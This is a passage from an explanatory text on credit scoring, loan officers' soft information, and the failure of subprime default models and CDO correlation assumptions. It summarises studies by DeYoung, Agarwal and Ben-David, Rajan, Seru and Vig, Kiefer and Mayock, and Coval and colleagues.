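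DeYoung and colleagues tested the model on 29,577 loans that 5,535 lenders made between 1984 and 2001. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, guaranteed part of each loan because the firms could not get ordinary credit. About 0.9 percent of the loans defaulted in an average quarter. Loans from banks that used scoring were about 23 percent more likely to default in a given quarter than loans from banks that did not, with distance and other characteristics held constant.

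At banks that didn't use credit scoring, borrowers farther from the lending office were more likely to default, as one would expect if loan officers learn more about firms they can visit. Distance had almost no effect at banks that used scoring. Scoring was associated with a default rate about 23 percent higher among borrowers within 25 miles of the office, but about 5 percent lower among those more than 50 miles away.

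This pattern could mean that scoring banks gave up useful knowledge about nearby firms, or that they accepted more risk everywhere but offset it on distant loans with better information than a remote officer could gather. DeYoung and colleagues think deliberate risk-taking is the more likely cause of the extra defaults, because interest rates predicted default best in groups with many scored loans. This suggests that the banks knew which borrowers were risky and charged them higher rates.

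The survey identified which banks used scoring but not which loans they scored, so the data cannot resolve the question. The results are also not clear evidence for letting officers overrule the score. When the researchers counted only banks that prohibited overrides as scoring banks, the increase in default was about 17 percent. But the comparison group then included banks that scored and allowed overrides, so comparing the two figures does not reveal which method was better.

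Small firms were also borrowing from more distant lenders. The median distance for these guaranteed loans stayed between about 6 and 7 miles until 1993, then rose to 10 miles by 1997 and 20 by 2001. Half of the loans that scoring banks made in 2001 went to firms at least 142 miles away. DeYoung, Frame and colleagues (2010) attribute at least half of the acceleration after 1993 to scoring. Before 1996, Wells Fargo had no branches outside California but was lending to small firms in nearly every state. Most small-business lending still remained local. Pattison, in *Distant Lending, Specialization*, puts the median distance between small firms and their lenders at under 10 miles, although it too has grown.

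### How a bank loses what its officers know

A bank can lose soft information when the loan officer who holds it is away or leaves. Drexler and Schoar (2011), in *Does Soft Information Matters?*, studied loan officers' unexpected absences due to illness, pregnancy, dismissal or retirement. The absent officers' clients became 15 percent more likely to miss a payment or fall into delinquency. They were also less likely to take a new loan from the bank and more likely to get one elsewhere. Some clients may have felt less obliged to pay a stranger, so the increase in missed payments measures the value of the whole relationship, not only of what the officer knew.

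Bank size matters too. Stein's theory, described earlier, predicts that officers in a large hierarchy will gather less of the knowledge that they cannot prove to their superiors. *Does Function Follow Organizational Form?* (Berger, Miller and colleagues, 2005) found that large banks were less willing than small ones to lend to firms without formal financial records. Large banks also lent at greater distances, dealt with borrowers more impersonally and had shorter relationships with them. These differences in how banks dealt with borrowers remained after the researchers allowed for the fact that firms and banks choose each other, which could make a simple comparison misleading.

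A bank can try to preserve soft information by turning it into a score. In *Hardening Soft Information*, Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a large European bank that let its officers do this in two ways. Officers answered a set questionnaire about each firm, which the bank converted into points. They could also propose an override, with written reasons, for a unit at headquarters to review. Officers at branches far from headquarters gave more favorable questionnaire answers, which their superiors did not adjust, but proposed fewer overrides. Filomeni and colleagues suspect that these officers were protecting their bonuses and careers.

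When two firms had the same final rating, the one whose branch was farther from the approving office received less credit. Managers may have been right to discount ratings from distant branches if they suspected officers of inflating them. But the discount also hurt the customers of distant officers who had answered honestly, and those officers could not prove their honesty through the answers they entered.

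A loan officer's authority may matter more than distance. Filomeni and colleagues cite Agarwal and Hauswald's study of a large American bank, in which officers at distant branches were more likely to write detailed notes supporting their recommendations if they had real power over the loan. Stein's argument would predict this.

### Paid to find loans

An experiment at one of the largest American banks shows that loan officers can stop using soft information even when the bank leaves its scores unchanged. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David 2014) examined more than 30,000 small-business applications that over 130 officers in New England handled in 2004 and 2005. Officers interviewed each applicant, read the credit reports and gave the firm a risk rating from 1 to 10. All of them earned a fixed salary until 2005, when the bank moved about half to a new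 pay plan meant to make them seek out customers. Those officers' salaries fell to 80 percent of the old level, but they could earn a bonus based on how much they lent, how many loans they made and how quickly they decided.

The bank put officers on the new pay if their records were in one of two personnel systems left over from a merger. Although this assignment was not random, the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans in 2004, so the later differences probably came from the new pay.

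The officers on bonuses made 31 percent more loans, and their average loan was 15 percent larger. The paper's tests detected no increase in the number or quality of applications, although its abstract says these officers attracted new ones. They mostly approved more of the applications they already received. They also lent more than the applicant had requested on 17.4 percent of loans, compared with about 3.5 percent for officers on salary.

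Firms approved by officers on bonuses had similar credit scores and paid similar interest rates to those approved by salaried officers, but 5.2 percent of their loans were at least 90 days late within a year, compared with 4.2 percent for salaried officers. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers on bonuses had ignored bad news that did not appear in the hard information. Larger loans explain part of the rise, since firms that received more than they had requested defaulted more often. But approval decisions also changed. Officers on bonuses gave credit bureau scores nearly twice as much weight as salaried officers did, and gave their own risk ratings about a third as much, a weight statistically indistinguishable from zero.

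The change also made defaults harder to predict. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a default model to the 2004 loans and applied it to those made in 2005. It still predicted defaults on loans made by salaried officers, but not on loans made by officers on bonuses. It failed mainly on unusually large loans, which were rare in the 2004 data. In early 2006 the bank's risk managers reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank returned all the officers to fixed salaries.

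The bank lost soft information without replacing any officers. The interviews continued and the officers still wrote down their ratings, but they had less reason to turn down a firm that looked good on paper. This kind of error can affect many loans at once, because all officers under the same pay plan have the same reason to ignore the same kind of warning.

### When officers overrule the score

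If officers know something a score leaves out, their overrides should turn out well. Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, found that officers used their discretion widely, especially for existing customers of middling credit quality. Officers relied mainly on soft information when customers had no credit history, as with young people, and otherwise mainly on hard information, such as how heavily a customer used a credit line.

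The loans that officers approved at their own discretion performed no differently from other loans. Filomeni and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the study, report that it covered consumer loans at German savings banks and compared these approvals with similar loans that had passed the automatic cut-off. If the score is useful, loans below the cut-off should perform worse than loans above it. Equal performance therefore suggests that the officers chose well and prevented some wrong refusals. The comparison does not show how many good applicants were still refused.

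Overrides do not always reflect better information. Filomeni and colleagues also cite work by Brown and others on nine Swiss banks, where officers adjusted ratings to cushion clients from changes in their financial scores. The adjustments had little connection with how the loans later performed, and officers made them more often at banks that tied interest rates to ratings. The officers seem to have been sparing their clients a higher rate at the expense of the bank or its other borrowers.

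Two officers can also reach different results with similar borrowers. *Gender and Credit Risk*, by Reynal-Querol and Montalvo, analyzed close to half a million loans and found that those handled by female officers had delinquency rates about 15 percent lower than those handled by male officers, at the same risk score. In the New England experiment, men on the bonus plan approved loans about 7 percent larger than women on the same plan. Some of the delinquency gap could come from differences in the borrowers each officer saw, but a borrower's chances should not depend on which officer is available.

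Officers may also misread what they learn. *Making Sense of Soft Information* examines this problem at a large American credit union whose officers could override its guidelines. It measures soft information as the share of words that signal a personal judgment, such as "I think" or "I assess", in officers' notes from the 45 days before a loan. It considers shared identity, as when the officer and the borrower are both men, as a possible source of bias. An officer who feels at ease with a borrower may mistake that feeling for evidence of good character, and a manager reading the notes cannot easily tell the two apart.

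*Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) finds that lenders' discretion plays only a minor role in whether they grant loans but a large one in what they charge. Discretion mattered most for small, unsecured loans to small, little-known firms, and in large banking markets where a few banks dominated. Some loan officers may have used it to offer lower rates to firms they trusted, and others to charge more when a firm had few alternatives. Its role in small loans to little-known firms shrank over time, so both practices probably became less common.

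### Who gained and who lost

Owners with clean personal credit histories gained the most from scoring, particularly if they wanted a small loan or lived far from a bank that would have considered them. Many had probably been wrongly refused before, or had never applied. Scoring with only hard information also increased lending in poorer neighborhoods. Berger, Frame and Miller report that an early version of a study by Frame, Padhi and Woosley found that scoring increased small-business lending twice as much in low- and moderate-income areas as in richer ones. DeYoung, Glennon and Nigro report that a later version found equal increases.

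The likely losers were sound firms that looked weak on paper because they kept poor records or their owners had damaged credit. They could still turn to a small bank that knew them, as many small banks continued to rely on local knowledge when lending. That knowledge seems to have remained useful. DeYoung, Glennon and colleagues (2020), in *Small Business Lending and Social Capital*, found that among government-guaranteed loans made between 1984 and 2012, rural loans were about 11 percent less likely to default than urban ones. Default was also about 5 percent less likely for each standard deviation increase in local social capital, roughly the strength of community ties. Rural firms may be safer for other reasons, but the results fit the idea that lenders learn more, and borrowers feel more obliged to repay, where people know one another.

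However, the number of American banks fell from about 14,500 in 1985 to 8,300 in 2000, which left these firms with fewer lenders to try. Nobody knows how many firms went without credit as a result. For example, a bakery might have loyal customers but an owner who fell behind on personal debts during a divorce. A loan officer who had watched the shop for years might have approved the loan. A bank that scores the owner counts the missed payments in full and may ignore the loyal customers, and the next bank may well use the same score.

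## Subprime mortgages: a model trained before lenders changed their behavior

At the New England bank, a default model fitted to one year's loans failed the next year because the bank had changed how it paid its officers. A similar failure happened on a much larger scale with American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with recent credit problems. Between 1997 and 2006, lenders across the market lost much of their incentive to check borrowers carefully, and models fitted to older loans badly underestimated how many new ones would default. By then, automated underwriting had earned a good reputation on safer mortgages.

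### Freddie Mac tests its software

During a wave of refinancing in 1992 and 1993, American mortgages took an average of two months to close, and lenders looked to computers for help. Many first tried to write software that applied underwriters' reasoning. According to Foote and colleagues, these programs were fast and consistent, but by 1995 the industry doubted their accuracy. The designers had not checked whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound.

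Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, released in 1995, used a statistical model of default instead. Freddie Mac would buy a loan rated "accept" without further analysis, while the lender had to examine the file more closely if the rating was "caution". An early Freddie Mac article about automated underwriting described Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 house. The mortgage payments alone would take nearly 45 percent of her income, above the usual limit of 28 percent for housing costs, but the lender approved her application in three days.

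Freddie Mac also ran the software on the roughly 1,000 loans it had used to compare its paper worksheet with its underwriters. Gates, Perry and Zorn published the results in 2002, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) gives the details. In the table, a delinquency figure of 1 means borrowers fell 90 days behind at the sample's average rate.

| Who accepted the loan | 1995 software: share of loans | 1995 software: delinquency | 2000 software: share of loans | 2000 software: delinquency |
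|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and underwriters | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Software only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Underwriters only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

When the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right far more often. The underwriters' opinions also added nothing to the 1995 software's ratings. Among the loans it accepted, those the underwriters liked did no better than those they disliked.

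The 2000 version accepted 87 percent of the loans, up from 45 percent for the 1995 version, and the ones it accepted still had fewer delinquencies than those the underwriters chose. But it also accepted many more bad loans. The figures imply that the 1995 version did not accept about nine in ten of the loans that became seriously delinquent, compared with about four in ten for the 2000 version. As Freddie Mac grew more confident in the software, it took on more risk to approve more borrowers.

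The test has limits. Freddie Mac was evaluating its own software, using loans from one lender's affordable-housing program years after they were made. It followed the borrowers only until mid-2001, before house prices fell nationally. Other models could also reject more poorer applicants than human judgment would. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review* (Collins, Harvey and Nigro, 2002) found that strict use of one bank's own scoring model would have refused more low- and moderate-income applicants than a simple judgmental system.

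### Why a lender stops asking questions

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought mostly safer mortgages. Subprime lenders sold most of their loans to private investors through securitization, in which a firm pools loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. Lenders securitized about 30 percent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that this increase changed which borrowers received loans. The figures below come from the paper's 2009 draft.

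Their argument extends Stein's theory about loan officers in large banks. A lender sees an applicant's hard information, such as a credit score, at no cost. It can also pay to gather soft information, such as whether the applicant's job is secure or an appraiser has inflated the house's value. A lender that keeps its loans bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so it will pay for soft information when the hard information leaves real doubt.

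Investors can't verify soft information, so the price they pay for a loan depends only on its hard information and interest rate. A lender that learns an applicant is a bad risk can still make the loan and sell it at the same price as a good one. Investors who understand this will pay less for every loan of that type. The lender then gains nothing by gathering soft information, so it stops. In Rajan and colleagues' model, lenders gather soft information only while the chance of having to keep a loan is high enough.

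If lenders were relying less on soft information, hard information should have explained more of the variation in the interest rates they charged. Rajan and colleagues tested this by predicting each loan's interest rate from the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. These two measures explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50 percent in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more similar, especially for scores below 600. The published version adds that interest rates became less accurate predictors of which borrowers would default.

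Default models fitted to credit scores began to fail. An improvement in the scores' accuracy would not explain that failure, though it might have justified giving the scores more weight.

### When the same score means a worse borrower

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern in past data may hold only while people keep behaving as they did when it formed. A new policy or market change can give them reasons to act differently, and forecasts based on the old pattern then go wrong. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

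Suppose 1,000 people with a credit score of 600 apply for similar mortgages. Of these, 800 have secure jobs, and 10 percent of them will default. The other 200 work for firms that are about to lay people off, and half of them will default. The two groups' credit files look the same. A lender that keeps its loans instead of selling them calls each applicant's employer, finds the 200 people whose jobs are at risk and turns them down. It makes 800 loans, and 80 of them default. A model fitted to these loans predicts a 10 percent default rate for borrowers with a score of 600.

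The lender then starts selling its loans. Calling employers costs money and doesn't raise the price investors pay, so the lender stops calling and approves all 1,000 applicants. The model predicts 100 defaults, but 180 borrowers default, 80 with secure jobs and 100 without. The applicants, the economy and the scoring formula haven't changed. But borrowers with a score of 600 are now riskier as a group, because nobody screens out those with insecure jobs. The data never recorded the calls, so the model had treated the low default rate they produced as a result of the score.

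Now suppose the lender never called the employers of applicants with a score of 760, because it expected few problems. The same people get loans as before, so the model's prediction for them stays accurate. The errors concentrate among borrowers for whom the calls used to matter.

More data from the years when the lender made the calls would only make the model's wrong estimate more precise. Data from later years would correct the estimate to 18 percent, but that rate would hold only until lenders changed their behavior again. In the meantime, the same error affects every loan with a score of 600.

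### Predicted and actual defaults

To see whether this had happened, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 268,000 subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized roughly 35 percent of such loans. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and amount of documentation. They then used the same model, without refitting it, to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitized about 70 percent.

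The first three columns of figures below show the results. The predicted rate is the actual rate minus the shortfall. The last two columns show the shortfall for separate models that the researchers refitted each year using all the loans made since 1997. Full-documentation borrowers proved their income and assets. Low-documentation borrowers did not prove their income, and some did not prove their assets either.

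| Year of loan | Actual default rate | Predicted rate | Shortfall, in points | Refitted, low documentation | Refitted, full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

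From 2001 to 2004, the predicted default rate fell by half while the actual rate fell only slightly. The average credit score rose from 611 to 639 over those years, which lowered the model's predictions. The model also rated borrowers with low interest rates as safer, and mortgage rates were falling across the economy. That general decline may therefore explain some of the model's early underestimate of defaults.

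The shortfall was largest where soft information should have mattered most. For 2006 loans, it was about a third smaller for borrowers whose credit scores were 70 points higher, and it was larger when down payments were smaller. It was also larger for low-documentation loans from 2003 onward. Differences in local house prices are unlikely to explain that gap, because low- and full-documentation loans were common in the same places, and 82 percent of the busiest ZIP codes were the same for both. But low-documentation borrowers may have been more vulnerable to a downturn, and they could more easily overstate their incomes.

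Rajan and colleagues also tested the method on loans from years when securitization was still low. They fitted models to earlier low-documentation loans and predicted defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000. The models underpredicted default rates by less than 1 percentage point, when actual rates were 11 to 12 percent. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the method did not produce large errors by itself.

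Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the shortfall. To test it, the researchers gave the refitted model the change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known. This made little difference for loans made from 2001 to 2004, most of which had their outcomes measured while prices were still rising. It cut the average shortfall from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans.

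The test probably understates the effect of house prices, because a state average hides steeper falls in particular cities. The refitted models were also trained mostly on data from years of rising prices, which contained little evidence of how borrowers behave when prices fall.

### Models that failed without securitization

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) found that mortgage default models also fail when lenders sell few loans to private investors. The study used records of millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. It fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from each of the other years.

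Models could make large errors even on loans issued a year after the ones they were fitted to. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults on loans from 2007. Using the actual later interest rates, unemployment and local house prices reduced that error to 12 percent. The model fitted to 2007 loans had an even larger error in the other direction, predicting more than four and a half times as many defaults as occurred on loans from 2015. A lender that relied on it would have refused many people who would have repaid.

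The models continued to mispredict defaults after private securitization had nearly disappeared. Even when given the actual later economic conditions, a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 home-purchase loans by 42 percent. A more flexible machine-learning method, which averages 2,000 decision trees, usually did worse than the standard model. Fitting the standard model to loans from both good and bad years generally made it more stable, but doing the same helped the machine-learning method little.

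Kiefer and Mayock think the models fail because the link between a borrower's situation when the loan is made and later misfortunes changes with the economy. In 2007, borrowers who put almost nothing down were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who put down at least 40 percent, other things equal. In 2016, the difference was about 1 point. A small down payment is much riskier just before house prices fall, however carefully the lender screened the borrower.

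These results weaken the case that securitization alone caused the earlier failure, but they don't rule it out as one cause. Lenders also became much more cautious after 2008. Some of the overprediction on later loans could be the Lucas critique in reverse, with borrowers at a given score being better risks than before because lenders screened more carefully.

### The argument over a score of 620

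*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) looked for direct evidence that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. The paper argues that investors followed a rule of thumb that made them more willing to buy loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 620 should be almost equally risky, so if the loans just above the line default more often, the likely reason is that lenders examined them less closely.

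Suppose 100 people apply with a credit score of 619 and 100 with a score of 620, and 10 in each group would default. A careful review would lead lenders to reject 4 of those 10. If lenders review only the applicants at 619, they make 96 loans there, and 6 of them, or about 6 percent, default. At 620 they make 100 loans, and 10 percent default. The borrowers with the slightly better score default more often. Keys and colleagues found this pattern among securitized subprime loans and concluded that lenders had screened less carefully because the loans were easier to sell.

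Bubb and Kaufman (2011) agree that lenders reviewed loans below 620 more carefully, but they attribute this to advice from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. Freddie Mac told lenders in 1995 to be cautious below 620, having found that borrowers below that score were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. Fannie Mae soon gave the same advice. A detailed review costs about the same at any score but catches fewer bad loans as scores rise, so a lender might sensibly stop doing them above some score even if it kept every loan.

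Both explanations predict a jump in defaults at 620, but only the first requires a jump in the share of loans that lenders sell. Bubb and Kaufman found that lending and defaults both jumped at 620 in their main sample, while the share sold did not. Misunderstood Finance (2011), a blog, quotes their conclusion that the jumps are not evidence that securitization caused lax screening. They think the cut-offs show that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could get lenders to follow their underwriting rules.

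Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They also said the 620 rule of thumb applied only to low-documentation loans, so it would not show up in a sample made up mostly of other loans. Keys, Seru and Vig later compared securitized loans with loans that banks kept, in both the prime and subprime markets, in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They found that securitization affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, and that lenders had changed how they handled information they did not report to investors.

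Lenders had another reason to treat 620 as a dividing line, so a jump in defaults at that score is weak evidence about securitization in the mortgage market as a whole. The claim is stronger for low-documentation subprime loans, where the later study and the default models support the same conclusion. The test by Rajan and colleagues does not depend on the 620 threshold, so it holds even if Bubb and Kaufman are right.

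### House prices and borrowers with good scores

Defaults also rose sharply on mortgages that were not subprime, which were most American mortgages. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, home buyers who borrowed in 2004 had an average credit score of 708, and 3.5 percent of them defaulted within two years. Those who borrowed in 2007 had an average score of 705, and 11.8 percent defaulted within two years. The scores were nearly the same, but house prices rose by an average of 21 percent in the two years after the 2004 loans and fell by an average of 12 percent in the two years after the 2007 loans.

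Economists disagree about what caused the preceding boom. Mian and Sufi found that total mortgage lending had grown fastest in low-income ZIP codes, and argued in 2009 that lenders had relaxed their income requirements. Adelino, Schoar and Severino split that growth into the number of loans and their average size, and found that only the number had grown faster in poorer areas. If lenders had started letting people with low incomes borrow unusually large amounts, the average size should have grown faster there too.

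Foote and colleagues checked this after correcting the data for second mortgages and overstated incomes, and found that average loan sizes had risen in proportion across the income range. Automated underwriting did let people borrow more relative to their incomes, but this happened in the 1990s. Foote and colleagues conclude that the boom of the 2000s came mainly from a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising, which made people want to borrow and lenders willing to lend. The technology may still have contributed. In an earlier version of the study, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) note that it made it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on that belief.

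Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal reach a similar conclusion from individual credit records. They find that mortgage debt grew mostly among borrowers with middling and good scores during the boom, and that these borrowers accounted for much of the later rise in defaults. Many were investors who owned more than one property. An investor with a good credit history may have less reason to keep paying when prices fall, because the property at risk is a rental and not the investor's home.

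These findings cover the whole housing market, so they do not contradict the evidence that screening got worse in one part of it. But they make it unlikely that careless subprime lending, or a scoring model's misjudgment of subprime borrowers, caused most of the damage.

Analysts also misjudged the risk that house prices would fall, a mistake that better screening would not have fixed. Rajan and colleagues cite research by Gerardi and others, who found that people in the market could have predicted how strongly foreclosures would respond to such a fall. Analysts' reports suggest that they considered one unlikely. A model can correctly link falling prices to defaults and still give a poor forecast if its users assume that prices will rise.

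### Dividing the blame

In the figures from Rajan and colleagues, the model fitted to 1997–2000 loans underestimated the default rate on 2006 loans by 25.5 percentage points. Refitting it with loans made through 2005 reduced the shortfall to 15.1 points, and adding future house prices reduced it to 6.1. Roughly 10 points of the error therefore came from using an outdated model and 9 from not knowing future house prices, which leaves 6 unexplained.

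Those three amounts do not measure the separate effects of the model, the economy and lenders' incentives. The 10 points include any decline in screening that had already shown up in the newer loans. The remaining 6 could reflect a further decline in screening, false incomes or local falls in house prices. Adding house prices before refitting the model might have divided the total differently.

Weaker incentives to screen are the most plausible explanation for much of the shortfall on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising and the old model missed by 4 to 8 points. They also help explain why the errors on low-documentation loans grew. The economy probably accounts for most of the surge in defaults on later loans, especially among borrowers with good scores. Better screening alone would not have made the forecasts accurate, because even for borrowers who had documented their income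 and assets, the refitted model underestimated the default rate on 2006 loans by almost 10 points. The people who assumed that a relationship from the late 1990s would last deserve more blame than the statistical technique, since Kiefer and Mayock's more flexible method did no better.

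## Mortgage securities: getting default correlation wrong

To value a subprime mortgage security, investors needed to know the average default rate, which the models underestimated, and the default correlation, which is the tendency of borrowers to default together. The correlation determines how bad the worst years are. Rating agencies had little data on it for mortgage securities, and a modest error in estimating it could make a risky security look almost riskless.

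### How correlation changes the worst years

The standard way to calculate the effect is a one-factor model. It gives each borrower a number, X, for how well the year goes:

X = √R × Z + √(1 − R) × e

Z is the common factor, which is the same for every borrower and is usually taken to be the state of the economy. The term e is the borrower's own luck, which is independent of Z and of other borrowers' luck. Z, e and X each follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. R is the asset correlation, which is the correlation between any two borrowers' values of X. A borrower defaults when X falls below a threshold, set so that the average chance of default is p.

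In a very large pool, individual luck cancels out and the default rate depends only on Z. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, worked out the resulting formula between 1987 and 1991, according to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*. International bank supervisors later built it into their capital rules, as the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes. The rules use the default rate that a pool should exceed only once in a thousand years:

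bad-year default rate = N[(G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and G is the inverse of N, so G(0.999) is 3.09. If p is 5 percent, G(p) is −1.645. With R at 0.05, the expression in square brackets equals −0.98, which gives a bad-year default rate of 16 percent. Raising R to 0.20 increases the bad-year default rate to 38 percent.

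| Asset correlation R | Chance that two given borrowers both default | Chance that over 15% of the pool defaults | Default rate exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | practically 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.31% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 0.44% | 3.8% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.52% | 5.4% | 38% |

The average default rate is 5 percent in every row, so a lender that checked only its average would see no difference between them. It would need many years of records to notice that pairs of borrowers defaulted together 0.52 percent of the time instead of 0.31 percent. R limits the benefit of adding more borrowers, much as the correlation between loan officers' errors limits the benefit of adding more officers.

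R is also easy to confuse with the correlation between defaults, which *Explaining the Correlation in Basel II* describes as much smaller in realistic models. In this example, an R of 0.20 gives a default correlation of about 0.06.

The Basel Committee set R at 0.15 for home mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards and similar debts. It chose these values by working backward from large banks' own capital figures and supervisors' records of past losses. The required capital for these loans is the share of the balance lost in a default, multiplied by the bad-year default rate minus p. If a bank loses 20 percent of the balance on each default and p is 5 percent, it needs capital equal to 5.3 percent of the loan at the mortgage value of R and 1.9 percent at the credit card value.

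### Slicing the pool, then slicing the slices

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds divided into claims, called slices, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, begin with a pool of two bonds. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior slice loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior slice loses its dollar only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice fails 1 percent of the time, a tenth as often as either bond. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time, as often as either bond. A correlation of 0.1 between the two defaults raises the senior slice's risk to 1.9 percent, nearly double its risk when defaults are independent.

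A larger share of the claims can look safe when the pool is larger. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default within five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. In each pool, a junior slice took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle slice took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior slice took the rest. The bonds would have been rated just below investment grade, but the senior slice, 88 percent of the pool, earned AAA, the top rating. The middle slice had a 2 percent chance of a loss and earned the lowest investment-grade rating.

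The researchers then pooled the 40 middle slices and divided that pool in the same way. Everything above the new junior slice was rated AAA, so 94 percent of the pool had the top rating even though the claims in it were barely investment grade.

Small errors in the inputs had much larger effects on this second layer. When the bonds' chance of default rose from 5 to 7.5 percent, their ratings fell only slightly, but the second-layer middle slice fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10 percent, that slice lost half its expected payoff, while the original senior slices lost about 0.01 percent of theirs.

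An error in correlation had a similar effect. Coval and colleagues label their starting correlation 0.20, but their results match an R of about 0.04 in the formula above, so their figure appears to be the weight on the common factor, √R. If so, doubling it to 0.40 raises R to 0.16, which is roughly the difference between the Basel values for credit cards and mortgages. The doubling cut the rating of the second-layer middle slice from AAA to the B range, well below investment grade.

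The simulation also assumes that defaults in one pool are independent of defaults in another. Second-layer CDOs made from subprime mortgages were more fragile than the simulated ones, because all their pools depended on American house prices.

### What the rating agencies assumed

*‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) explains that the big rating agencies judged mortgage CDOs in two steps. One group rated the slices of the original mortgage pools, and a different group then rated the CDOs made from those slices, using methods designed for pools of corporate debt. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities backed by the same type of loan at 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry.

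This was not obviously reckless, because losses on different pools of American mortgages had an average correlation of only 0.06 between 1995 and 2002. But house prices rose through most of that period, so the data contained hardly any bad years.

The deeper problem was comparing slices of mortgage pools with companies. A company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, and pooling many companies' debts spreads that risk. A slice of a mortgage pool already rests on thousands of borrowers, whose individual bad luck has largely canceled out. Most of the remaining risk comes from events that affect them all, such as a national fall in house prices, and pooling many such slices barely reduces it. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried modeling the mortgages underneath the slices and found a correlation between slices of about 0.8. They were not responsible for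 rating these CDOs and never wrote up the result.

The table compares the default rates that Standard & Poor's CDO software assumed in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.2% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.2% |
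| BBB | 0.488% | 56.1% |

Mortgage CDOs were made from these securities. Few of the securities rated AAA had defaulted, although the agencies had downgraded many, but CDOs built from the BBB slices failed in large numbers. By 2009, more than 70 percent of the CDOs of asset-backed securities (mostly mortgage securities) that banks issued in the second half of 2006 had breached their terms badly enough to count as in default, as had more than 80 percent of those issued in 2007. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 slices from such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 fell from AAA to junk.

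These failures do not by themselves prove that the agencies underestimated correlation. The default model fitted to late-1990s subprime loans predicted that 7.7 percent of the 2006 loans would default, and 33.2 percent did. If the true average was 7.7 percent, the one-factor formula gives a default rate of 33.2 percent or more about once in 270,000 trials when R is 0.05, and about once in 100 when R is 0.20. A single crisis therefore can't show whether the estimate of the average or of the correlation was too low. The estimated average was probably too low as well, because the same model had underpredicted defaults while house prices were still rising.

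*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) names reliance on models that ignored economy-wide default correlation as one of the main causes of the ratings collapse, but calls its evidence for this anecdotal. It also finds that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers shopped for the most generous agency. More than 80 percent of slices had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping is unlikely to explain most of the collapse.

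### A formula its users distrusted

*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) applied the Gaussian copula to credit, and journalists later blamed the method for the crisis. The one-factor model covers a single period, so it gives the chance that borrowers default within, say, five years, but not when in that period they default. Li wanted the timing too, because some securities pay out according to which company in a group defaults first.

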